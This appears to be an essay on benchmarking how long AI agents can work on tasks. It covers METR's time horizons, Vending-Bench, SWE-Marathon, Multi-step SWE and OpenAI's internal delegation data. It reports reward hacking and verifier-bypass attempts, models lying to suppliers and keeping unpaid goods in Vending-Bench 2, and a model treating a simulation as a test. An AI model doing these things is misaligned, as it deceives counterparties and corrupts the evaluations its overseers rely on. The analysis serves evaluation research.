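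The new estimates differ most from METR's for six models, mostly of the GPT-4 generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the curves are almost the same. On task families left out of the fit, the new statistical model predicted results better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. However, the improvement for any one language model was usually too small to separate from noise.

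Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability scores, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), better than their own time horizons did. So METR's chart may measure general ability at software tasks better than it measures the human time that ability corresponds to. This criticism casts more doubt on the minutes and hours on the chart's vertical axis than on the exponential growth, which they don't dispute.

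The old suite has no data beyond 30 hours, and f may not stay straight there. If difficulty were flat from 40 hours to 600, the same 15-fold range as 2 to 30 minutes, a model only slightly better than Astra could jump from a horizon of one working week to one of fifteen. If f became steeper instead, progress would seem to stall even though models kept improving at the same rate. A straight-line fit can't reveal either case. To detect them, researchers would have to plot the difficulty of each long task against its length, which requires many long tasks and reliable human completion times.

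### Timing people

To measure the error in its human times, METR compared different people's times on the same task, and compared its researchers' estimates with the times people later achieved. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's typical time, and averaging three successful attempts narrows that range to a factor of about 1.8. About 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the actual time. But Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the suite's human times are expert estimates rather than measurements, including the times for most tasks of eight hours or longer.

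Random errors in the listed task times don't fully cancel out, because a suite contains more five-hour tasks than 20-hour tasks. A task listed at 20 hours is therefore more likely to be a shorter task listed too high than a longer one listed too low, so the longest listed times are probably too high on average. This lengthens the estimated horizons of models near the top of the suite.

METR estimated the size of this effect by adding artificial errors to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero error. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third but made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. The method is unreliable, since adding about as much error as METR thinks the data already contains sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. METR couldn't rule out any correction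 from zero to 60%.

METR also discards failed human attempts, which causes an error in the other direction. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish, so leaving them out makes the task look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. This increase is about as large as METR's correction for noise, so the two could roughly offset each other for Opus 4.6. For older models, which the noise barely affects, accounting for failures would still raise the estimate.

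The people METR timed may also have been unrepresentative. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* harshly criticizes the human times. The HCAST team recruited 140 people, mostly through METR employees' professional contacts, and METR's first suite had about three timed successes per task. Witkin also objects that the team paid people by the hour, so slower workers earned more.

Participants were paid by the hour, but bonuses reduced the incentive to work slowly. By Witkin's own account, a person who completed a task earned a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people took, and the fastest person earned another full hourly rate multiplied by that average. On a task with a four-hour average, someone on $100 an hour would get $200 for finishing and another $400 for being fastest, while each extra hour spent on the task paid $100. A person with no hope of being fastest could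 still earn more by working slowly, so some of the recorded times are probably too long.

The criticism of the sample is harder to answer, because three people from one professional network can't establish how long a task takes software engineers in general. METR says its times probably exceed what an expert familiar with the project would need, so a "12-hour task" may take an employee who knows the code considerably less time.

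These errors affect the estimated growth rate much less than the horizons themselves, because an error shared by all the tasks leaves the slope of the trend unchanged. When ErnestScribbler shifted the human times by the typical difference between people, the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. No variation in the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the human completion times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for easy ones. Strong models' horizons would then be underestimated more than weak models', and growth would be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and has asked METR for what is missing.

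### Leaked answers and cheating

A model can pass a task without the ability the task is meant to test, for example if its training data included the solution. Witkin estimates that about a third of the HCAST task families he could identify in the first suite had public solutions, and that nearly two thirds carried some risk of this kind. METR counts far fewer in the second suite, 34 public tasks out of 228. Removing those tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, which is good evidence against widespread memorization of them. If Witkin's broader count is right, though, some exposed tasks remained after METR removed the public ones.

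Opus 4.6 was the exception, losing 40% of its horizon, mostly because of a few research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR thinks Opus 4.6 is good at optimization problems, which RE-Bench consists of. Even if METR is right, a handful of tasks accounts for nearly five hours of the model's 12-hour horizon.

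Reward hacking distorts the estimates more, because some models do it more than others. Suppose an agent with a two-hour horizon completes 35% of four-hour tasks legitimately and gets a passing score on another 20% by exploiting the scoring. If METR counted those runs as successes, the agent's success rate on four-hour tasks would be 55%, and its estimated horizon would be six hours.

Counting the exploits as failures lowers the horizon from six hours to two. That may be too strict, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks properly without the shortcut. If it would have solved half of them, the horizon is about three hours. The estimate therefore depends on a judgement about what the agent would have done. Reviewers also have to find the exploits, and any they miss count as successes.

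Cheating has little effect on a time-horizon estimate if the model rarely cheats. In a review of GPT-5 described in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR detected many cases of cheating but still published a horizon. In June 2026, it could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of reward hacking.

Adding more long tasks won't stop agents from exploiting weaknesses in the scoring. A longer task gives an agent more time to find a weakness and gives reviewers a longer log to read. Developers also train models on automatically scored tasks, and the Qwen Team's experiments showed that this can teach a model to look for such weaknesses. If newer models cheat more and reviewers miss a constant share of the cheating, the estimates will overstate how fast time horizons are growing.

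### Which comparisons survive

Time-horizon rankings are fairly reliable when the models' estimates are far apart. Every model attempts the same tasks, with the same human completion times, so an error in those times affects all the estimates. METR calculates each model's confidence interval separately, so overlap between two intervals overstates the uncertainty about which model has the longer horizon.

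Time-horizon estimates are less reliable for ranking neighbouring models. METR's published figures put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about twice GPT-5.2's six hours. Counting only unpublished tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to just over seven hours. If GPT-5.2's figure moved as little as most models' did, Opus 4.6's horizon would be only a tenth to a third longer. Cheating can also reverse the order of two models, and it may not be possible to rank a model like GPT-5.6 Sol at all.

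The growth rate is the most reliable result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. Opus 4.6, released roughly a year later, had a horizon of 12 hours, or nearly eight after METR adjusted for noise. Either figure implies a doubling time of three to four months. Small accelerations are much harder to establish, because most of METR's corrections shorten the newest models' horizons more than the older ones'. Lee wrote in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the recent speed-up was real or a statistical artifact.

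The shape of the growth is also uncertain. METR found that an exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Moss reanalysed the data and concluded that they can't be used to distinguish between different growth trajectories. Curves that fit past data similarly can diverge quickly afterwards, so the growth rate is a much better basis for forecasting the next few doublings than for forecasting several years ahead.

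A single time-horizon estimate deserves the least confidence. An error of a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress if horizons double every 131 days. If the interval for GPT-6 Astra is proportionally as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, its estimated horizon of one working week could be anything from two days to more than five weeks. These estimates also come from tasks that are cleaner than most real work.

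## Other ways to test long runs

METR needs a human completion time for every task to estimate a time horizon, and those times are hardest to get for the longest tasks. It also scores each run as a pass or a fail, so an agent that goes wrong in the first hour gets the same score as one that fails only one test. Other evaluations don't need a human completion time for each task, and most also give a graded score.

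### Time budgets

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares people and agents at several time budgets on seven tasks, which METR later used in its time-horizon suite. The tasks include speeding up a kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics chip, or GPU) and fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions. Each person or agent got a starting solution, a machine with one to six GPUs and a way to score their progress, and could keep improving the solution until time ran out. The human data come from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 machine-learning experts.

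With two hours per problem, the best agents, which used o1-preview or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

However, the researchers built the 32-hour budget out of separate attempts and kept the best one, so the experts' score at that budget is roughly the best of four eight-hour attempts by different people. Because nobody worked on a problem for 32 hours, the score is weak evidence of whether one person or agent can stay on task for that long.

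Keeping the best attempt favors agents that are fast but inconsistent. Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, but they submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as the experts and occasionally found an excellent one. If 1 in 50 half-hour runs finds such a solution, four runs have an 8% chance of finding at least one, and the 64 runs that fit into 32 hours have a 73% chance. On the kernel problem, both models beat all nine experts.

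The experts' lead at eight hours has since disappeared on at least some of the problems. In METR's time-horizon runs, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always matched the average human score on four of them. Wijk and colleagues had already warned that their problems were smaller than those in real research engineering, with clearer goals and quicker feedback. They also pointed out that tokens cost very little compared with expert labour, so an agent and an expert given equal hours have very unequal budgets.

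### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed comparing agents and people at the same cost in dollars. An agent's expenditure horizon on an optimization problem is the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The agent's costs include both the model and the experiments it runs.

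METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Contributors have set 82 records since May 2024, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two prolific contributors estimated that six of their records had taken about 140 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also used an AI model to estimate the effort behind each record, and raised those estimates because the model's figures were too low for the six known cases. This gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

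Six models then worked alone from record 78, which trained in 85.56 seconds, with up to $10,000 each over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300. At that point it had achieved a speedup of about 1.3%, the same as $3,300 of human labour would buy at METR's rate of $2,500 per 1%. Its final solution was about 1.5% faster than the starting record, whereas $10,000 of human labour would have bought 4%. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, because their apparent gains were noise that disappeared when METR reran their solutions.

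Even if an agent does better than a person for $1,000, METR doesn't expect ten runs to produce ten times the gain, because an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement and soon runs out of them. For the same reason, the horizon is shorter when other agents have already optimized the starting point. Record 78 already included at least one AI-generated improvement.

The dollar score picks up differences that a pass mark would miss. If METR had required a 2% speedup, all six models would have failed. But the horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

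| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the estimated human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest cost GPT-5.5 comes out ahead. METR's estimate of that cost is probably too low, because it leaves out about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion that one of the two contributors reported over a year. Spread over that person's 18 records, that is about 28 hours each, more than the six sampled records took on average.

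Other choices made the agents look worse or better than they are. They had constant access to 32 GPUs, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' cost, which METR thinks a better scaffold would reduce. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. One rejected trick stopped training the first time the model reached the target score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so the figures are at least a model generation old.

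The measure also depends on agents running out of ideas before people do. If an agent kept up with people at every budget, the two curves would never cross, and the measure would give no horizon.

### A year of selling snacks

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine and has no task to finish. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It emails wholesalers, stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Another model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from the price, the weather and the day of the week. Each decision is easy, but a forgotten order can leave the machine empty weeks later.

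The score was the agent's net worth at the end, counting cash and unsold stock, and had no maximum. A run ended after 2,000 messages or when the agent had failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. A typical run used about 25 million tokens. The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and had to keep notes on the rest.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for one person who played for five hours. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and every model had runs that broke down. The breakdowns had no clear connection with when the context window filled up. A pass mark of, say, $500 would have hidden how far ahead Sonnet's best runs were and how gradually other models declined. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, made money for months, then used its tools less and less until its net worth stopped growing.

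Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. Backlund and Petersson developed the original at the same company. The new version adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A run takes 60 to 100 million tokens.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Opus 5. Sol's runs cost $104 each, compared with $810 for Astra's. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's result, so there is still plenty of room for higher scores.

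A bank balance reflects more than persistence, and it includes all profit from dishonest conduct. Andon Labs found that the best models kept up steady activity all year and got good prices from suppliers. Some got those prices by lying. Opus 5.5 told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00 per soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it had never paid for.

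Models can also recognize the simulation. According to 新智元's Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November 2026. The model recalled from the Vending-Bench paper how the simulation calculates sales, and treated a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints as traps. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. An agent that thought the business was real might have traded more boldly.

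*AutoVend* (2026) is a later, larger simulation in which one agent runs 20 sites from a shared warehouse and pays for every visit. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has agents start real businesses instead. Eight of the businesses on its page had each made at most four sales and lost between $18 and $503.

### Software projects of a hundred hours

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 projects that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, such as writing a C compiler in Rust or building a clone of Slack. They ran 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on each project, with a time limit of 2 to 10 hours per run. The average run used 27.2 million tokens, and the longest used 877 million. No combination passed more than 30% of its runs.

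The models of June 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had a lot of room to improve on these projects. But SWE-Marathon still gives one verdict on the finished work, so an agent that builds most of a compiler can score the same as one that builds nothing. In 10.2% of runs, the submitted work contained a clear attempt to bypass the verifier. The verifier caught all 132 attempts that were identified, though the researchers could have missed any that left no trace.

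Partial credit is one way to distinguish failed runs from one another. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, described in *The Agent Board* (2026), gives partial credit on 46 command-line tasks, with runs that average 9.8 million tokens. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) instead divides each of 69 projects into 5 to 15 stages and grades every stage. Each stage (a "step" in the paper) is a whole engineering request with a limit of two to four hours. In one project, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then upgrades it, version by version, to 5.5. Each stage starts from the code the agent left at the end of the previous one, and most verifiers also recheck earlier features. A run solves the project only if it passes every stage.

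Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the nine models tested, passed 56.8% of stages but solved the whole project in only 18.5% of runs. If each stage had been an independent 56.8% chance, it would have passed eight in a row about 1% of the time, so its successes must have been concentrated in certain runs and projects. In the first fifth of a project, 54.7% of its runs had passed every stage so far, and by the last fifth only 19.2% had. For every model, this share dropped most sharply between the first and second fifths. Time limits had little to do with the failures, since only 12% of failed stages ran to within five minutes of the limit.

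Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the stages that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Faults inherited from earlier stages would produce this pattern, but so would a mix of easy and hard projects. Separating these explanations requires starting agents at each stage from a correct version of the earlier work, which Zeng and colleagues plan to do. Without those results, nobody can calculate a horizon residual for the benchmark.

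Peng and colleagues recommend that a benchmark state both how many stages a task has and how long its longest chain of dependent stages is. A hundred independent renames, for example, make up many stages with almost no dependence between them. In Multi-step SWE, agents solved the upgrade projects, which form long chains, in 2.9% of runs. When the task was to speed up one part of an existing library after another, they succeeded in 15.0% of runs. Dependence may explain some of that gap, but the two kinds of work also differ in other ways.

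GPT-6 Astra, which led Vending-Bench 2 and has METR's longest published time horizon, solved the whole project in 6.9% of runs. Opus 5.5, which led on this test, made $6,000 less than Astra on Vending-Bench 2. The two tests use different scaffolds, and the uncertainty ranges of the models' solve rates overlap slightly. Still, a model that leads on one long test can evidently be well behind on another, which is hard to explain if staying on task is a single skill.

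### Succeeding every time

A company can't tell from an agent's average success rate whether the agent will get through a week of doing the same job every morning without a failure. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding k times in a row is p^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has an 81% chance of succeeding twice in a row, 66% of four times and 43% of eight. For a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would have to succeed 98.7% of the time.

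Benchmarks more often report the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. For the same agent, that chance is 99% with two runs. This figure is appropriate when someone can pick out the good attempt, as the scoring in RE-Bench allowed, but it is misleading when nobody checks the result or when a failed attempt does harm, such as sending a customer the wrong email.

The 43% also assumes that the agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. Another agent might always succeed on nine tasks in ten and always fail on the tenth. It would also average 90%, but it would succeed in all eight runs on 90% of tasks, and a user who knew which tasks it fails on could rely on it for the rest. Only repeated runs can distinguish the two agents. GPT-5 fell between them in METR's tests, where some tasks near its time horizon had the same result in every run and others mixed results.

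Benchmarks of very long tasks rarely report how often an agent succeeds in every run, but the Multi-step SWE results put a ceiling on it. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 51 of its 276 runs, and those successes covered 22 projects. One success for each of the 22 leaves 29 more. A project solved in all four runs uses up three of these, so there can be at most nine such projects, or 13% of the 69. The same calculation for other models gives the last column of this table:

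| Model | Average success per run | Solved at least once in four runs | Solved in all four runs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 14% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 21.7% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 15.9% | 3% |

Gemini 4 Argon solved more projects at least once than Fable 5.1 did, but it can't have solved more than three of them every time. A user might prefer Argon if they can test the results and try again, but otherwise they have more reason to choose Fable.

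High reliability takes many runs to establish. An agent with a true success rate of 69% will still succeed eight times out of eight in about 5% of trials, so a perfect score over eight runs is weak evidence of a 90% success rate. Ruling out a rate below 90% with 95% confidence takes 29 successes in a row. A single long run of SWE-Marathon can cost hundreds of dollars, and five runs of the full benchmark cost tens of thousands, so benchmarks with very long tasks usually stop at four or five runs per task.

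| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Time budget (RE-Bench) | How the ranking of people and agents changes as both get more time | Whether one agent can work productively for the whole of a budget made up of separate attempts |
| Expenditure horizon (NanoGPT) | How much it is worth spending on an agent that works alone on a measurable problem | How much an agent helps a person, or a precise figure when the cost of human progress is uncertain |
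| Simulated business (Vending-Bench) | Whether an agent keeps making sensible decisions over thousands of messages | How much of the profit came from persistence rather than bargaining or deceit |
| Very long project with one verdict (SWE-Marathon) | Whether agents can finish work far longer than most benchmark tasks | How close a failed run came, or where it went wrong |
| Project graded in stages (Multi-step SWE) | Where in a project runs begin to fail | Whether later stages fail because of inherited faults, unless agents also start them from correct code |
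| Repeated runs | Whether an agent succeeds every time on the same task | Very high reliability, without dozens of runs per task |

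## Long tasks in real work

METR, Andon Labs and the other benchmark builders designed their tasks to be scored. People who give work to an agent usually just want it done, and they may not have decided what a good result would look like. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how agents handle such requests, using jobs its own researchers gave them in 2026.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

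OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need for them. An AI agent then judged whether each task had succeeded. The analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November update, gives estimated success rates for agents working on their own. From March to October, these rates rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

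METR's formula gives rough time horizons from these rates if the two groups are treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale. In October the log-odds of success fell by 0.46 as task length doubled from the first group to the second, which puts the 50% horizon at 2 hours 13 minutes and the 80% horizon at 16 minutes.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
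| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6 times in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the implied 80% horizon barely changed. This suggests that agents got much better at long jobs without becoming dependable on short ones. The 80% estimate deserves little weight, though, because it extends a line through two points to tasks a tenth as long.

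In the six months before the September report, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. If that share also applied in March, when agents completed 13% of such tasks alone, then they completed more than 26% in total, including those where a person intervened.

In the same September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, since a system can be capable of a job and still fail at it most of the time. But the announcement describes the best an agent can do, and a researcher deciding whether to delegate a task needs to know how often the agent succeeds.

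The rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. The November report gives an unaided success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* include more of the breakdown.

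| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Inference and serving code | 25% |

Agents do best on tasks that mostly involve reading and reporting, and worst on tasks where they have to build something that other systems depend on. Task length may explain some of the difference, since answering a question probably takes a person less time than writing serving code.

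OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, which could account for part of the rise since March. The success rate would rise with no change in the model if researchers stopped delegating tasks that agents do badly, and it would fall if they trusted agents with harder work. OpenAI's September data suggest at least some shift toward harder work, because researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often.

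### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that the famous charts badly mislead people about what AI can do. He estimates that agents inside OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for its model Gemini 4 Argon, covering a single period, and Naam estimates from it that the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes.

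He compares these with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five points on the index equal one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The extrapolated horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times its figure. The horizon in the original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, comes out more than 100 times too long.

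If the gap stayed at 33 times, which is about five doublings, and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real work would lag the benchmark by only a year and a half. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. The rough calculation above supports this claim, with an 80% horizon that rose by only about a quarter between March and October.

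Some of the gap comes from what he chose to compare. The nine hours is a projection from a general index. METR's measured 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure, though Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI's researchers were using in October. At 50% success the difference is still large and needs explaining, since METR's 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is 18 times the implied 2 hours 13 minutes.

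### Whose hours

METR times people who are new to a task. An employee who knows the code can be far quicker, as much as ten times as fast according to an estimate Naam cites. In the shop example, a newcomer might need an hour to find the rounding rule, which the developer who wrote it could fix in six minutes. The agent has the same work to do in both cases, but the task counts as an hour long by the newcomer's time and six minutes long by the developer's.

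If OpenAI's task lengths are the times insiders would take, a tenfold correction would raise its 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to about three. The 50% horizon would rise from 2 hours 13 minutes to 22 hours, which is within a factor of two of Astra's 40 hours and well inside the uncertainty of METR's long estimates.

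This explanation has two weak points. First, a tenfold correction is the top of the range, and a threefold one would still leave an elevenfold gap at 80%. Second, OpenAI describes task length only as the time a human would take, without specifying how well that human knows the project. If the estimates already assume a newcomer, no correction is needed.

Errors in estimated task lengths also distort the results. METR's advance estimates were sometimes far off, and OpenAI's are unlikely to be much better. Some tasks labelled as 15 minutes will actually take two hours, which lowers the success rate on short tasks and shortens the 80% horizon. Easy tasks mislabelled as long raise the success rate on long tasks.

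### Requests that nobody could fulfil

METR checks that its tasks are possible and repairs or removes those with confusing instructions. Researchers in a hurry don't check their requests this way. Some requests leave out something essential, some rest on a mistake, and some fail because a tool is down. Naam's 16-minute figure is already adjusted for ambiguous requests, unsolvable requests and tool errors, and would be lower without that adjustment.

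A few such requests shorten a time horizon by a surprising amount, especially at 80%. The agent used earlier to illustrate METR's curve has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. Suppose a fixed share of requests now fail regardless of length, and the agent does as well as before on the rest.

| Requests that always fail | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 min | 24 min |
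| 5% | 106 min | 17 min |
| 10% | 93 min | 11 min |
| 15% | 79 min | 5 min |
| 25% | 54 min | none |

If one request in ten is hopeless however good the model is, the 50% horizon drops by less than a quarter and the 80% horizon by more than half. If one in four is hopeless, the agent never reaches 80% success, even on tasks that take a few seconds. The 80% horizon on real work therefore partly measures how well people write requests. It can also stall while models improve, because better models don't reduce the share of hopeless requests. That may be why the implied 80% horizon in OpenAI's data barely moved.

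An agent can sometimes recover from an incomplete request by asking a question. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) tested this by deleting parts of the complete instructions for long tasks, such as part of the goal, a constraint or an input. They then ran agents on the shortened versions to see which deletions made the task fail, which made results vary and which made no difference. The final set has 285 tasks. When agents could question a simulated user, leading models differed widely in how well they recovered. Some asked poor questions, some asked too many, and some misread the answers.

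The ability to work out what a user wants doesn't seem to rise automatically with problem-solving ability. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi's November 2026 review of GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's summary of mostly negative user feedback, and nobody has measured the effect, but it matches the pattern in OpenAI's figures.

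Asking a question can lower an agent's score under OpenAI's measure too, because a task no longer counts as one the agent did alone if a researcher has to step in to clarify the request. An agent that rightly stops to ask may therefore score lower than one that guesses correctly.

### Tasks chosen for a benchmark

METR's tasks also leave out things that make ordinary work difficult, and Witkin quotes METR's own list of the differences. The tasks have automatic scoring, which limits how open-ended they can be. The agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone else. Few tasks require care with a limited resource, and few heavily penalize a single mistake. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" failed on a job that involved both a colleague and an action it couldn't easily undo.

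Benchmark builders mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years, according to METR's January 2026 note on the limits of its measure. Models will probably improve faster on these tasks than on a random sample of work, because the selection leaves out jobs that nobody expects agents to manage soon.

The same note gives examples of how poorly a horizon measured on one kind of work can apply to another. METR's method produced similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of the models' poor vision. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs with real prices, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often models succeeded at it. The note has no explanation for this, although pay should be a decent proxy for hours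 of work.

These differences can plausibly account for most of the gap that Naam found, but the gap still matters. Someone who wants to know whether an agent will finish a job without supervision needs its success rate on similar jobs, and for people doing AI research the company figures are a much better guide to that than METR's chart. Naam is less convincing when he calls the charts wrong, because METR's figure measures something narrower, which is how agents do on clean tasks compared with workers new to them.

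### Work that passes the tests and still isn't finished

A verifier that checks code with tests can pass code that a colleague would send back. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but when METR reviewed the passing work by hand, none of it was ready to merge.

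The code usually did its main job, but it lacked tests or documentation, broke the project's formatting rules, or was harder to read and maintain than it should have been. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes on average to make a passing attempt usable, about a third of the time an experienced developer would take to do the whole task. A passing attempt would therefore save roughly two thirds of the work on average. Since 38% of attempts passed, the saving over all the tasks would be about a quarter if the failures saved nothing, minus the time spent reading the failures.

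A larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), asked maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 agent-written patches. Reviewers are strict and inconsistent with human work too, so METR also gave them human-written patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of those. METR divided agents' approval rates by this baseline, so a 34% approval rate would become a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent patches that passed the automated tests.

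Human developers revise their work after review comments, while the agents had one attempt. Better instructions might also have fixed some of the faults, since an agent can follow a formatting rule once it is told the rule. The study therefore shows that a SWE-bench score overstates how much work is ready to use, but it doesn't show that agents can't do better.

The loss is hard to express as a time horizon. If a quarter of all passing results were unusable regardless of task length, the two-hour agent would have a 50% horizon of 54 minutes, as in the last row of the table above. If half were unusable, it would have no 50% horizon. The unusable share is probably smaller for shorter tasks, since there is less to get wrong in a five-line fix.

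OpenAI's researchers have the same complaint about their own agents. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction, and that the agents still struggle with research judgment, software quality and planning experiments. These hidden mistakes take more work to fix than obvious ones, because someone has to find them first.

### Useful at 35%

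An agent that fails two times in three can still be worth using. Suppose a researcher spends 20 minutes describing a six-hour task and checking the result. At a 35% success rate, the agent does an average of 2.1 hours' worth of work per attempt, so the researcher saves nearly 1.8 hours after those 20 minutes. The saving shrinks if checking takes much longer, as it does when failed work looks finished.

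OpenAI's researchers seem to find its agents worth using. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers in an internal poll preferred working with the company's newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These researchers aren't neutral judges and don't pay for the agents themselves, but they probably wouldn't keep using them if the agents wasted their time.

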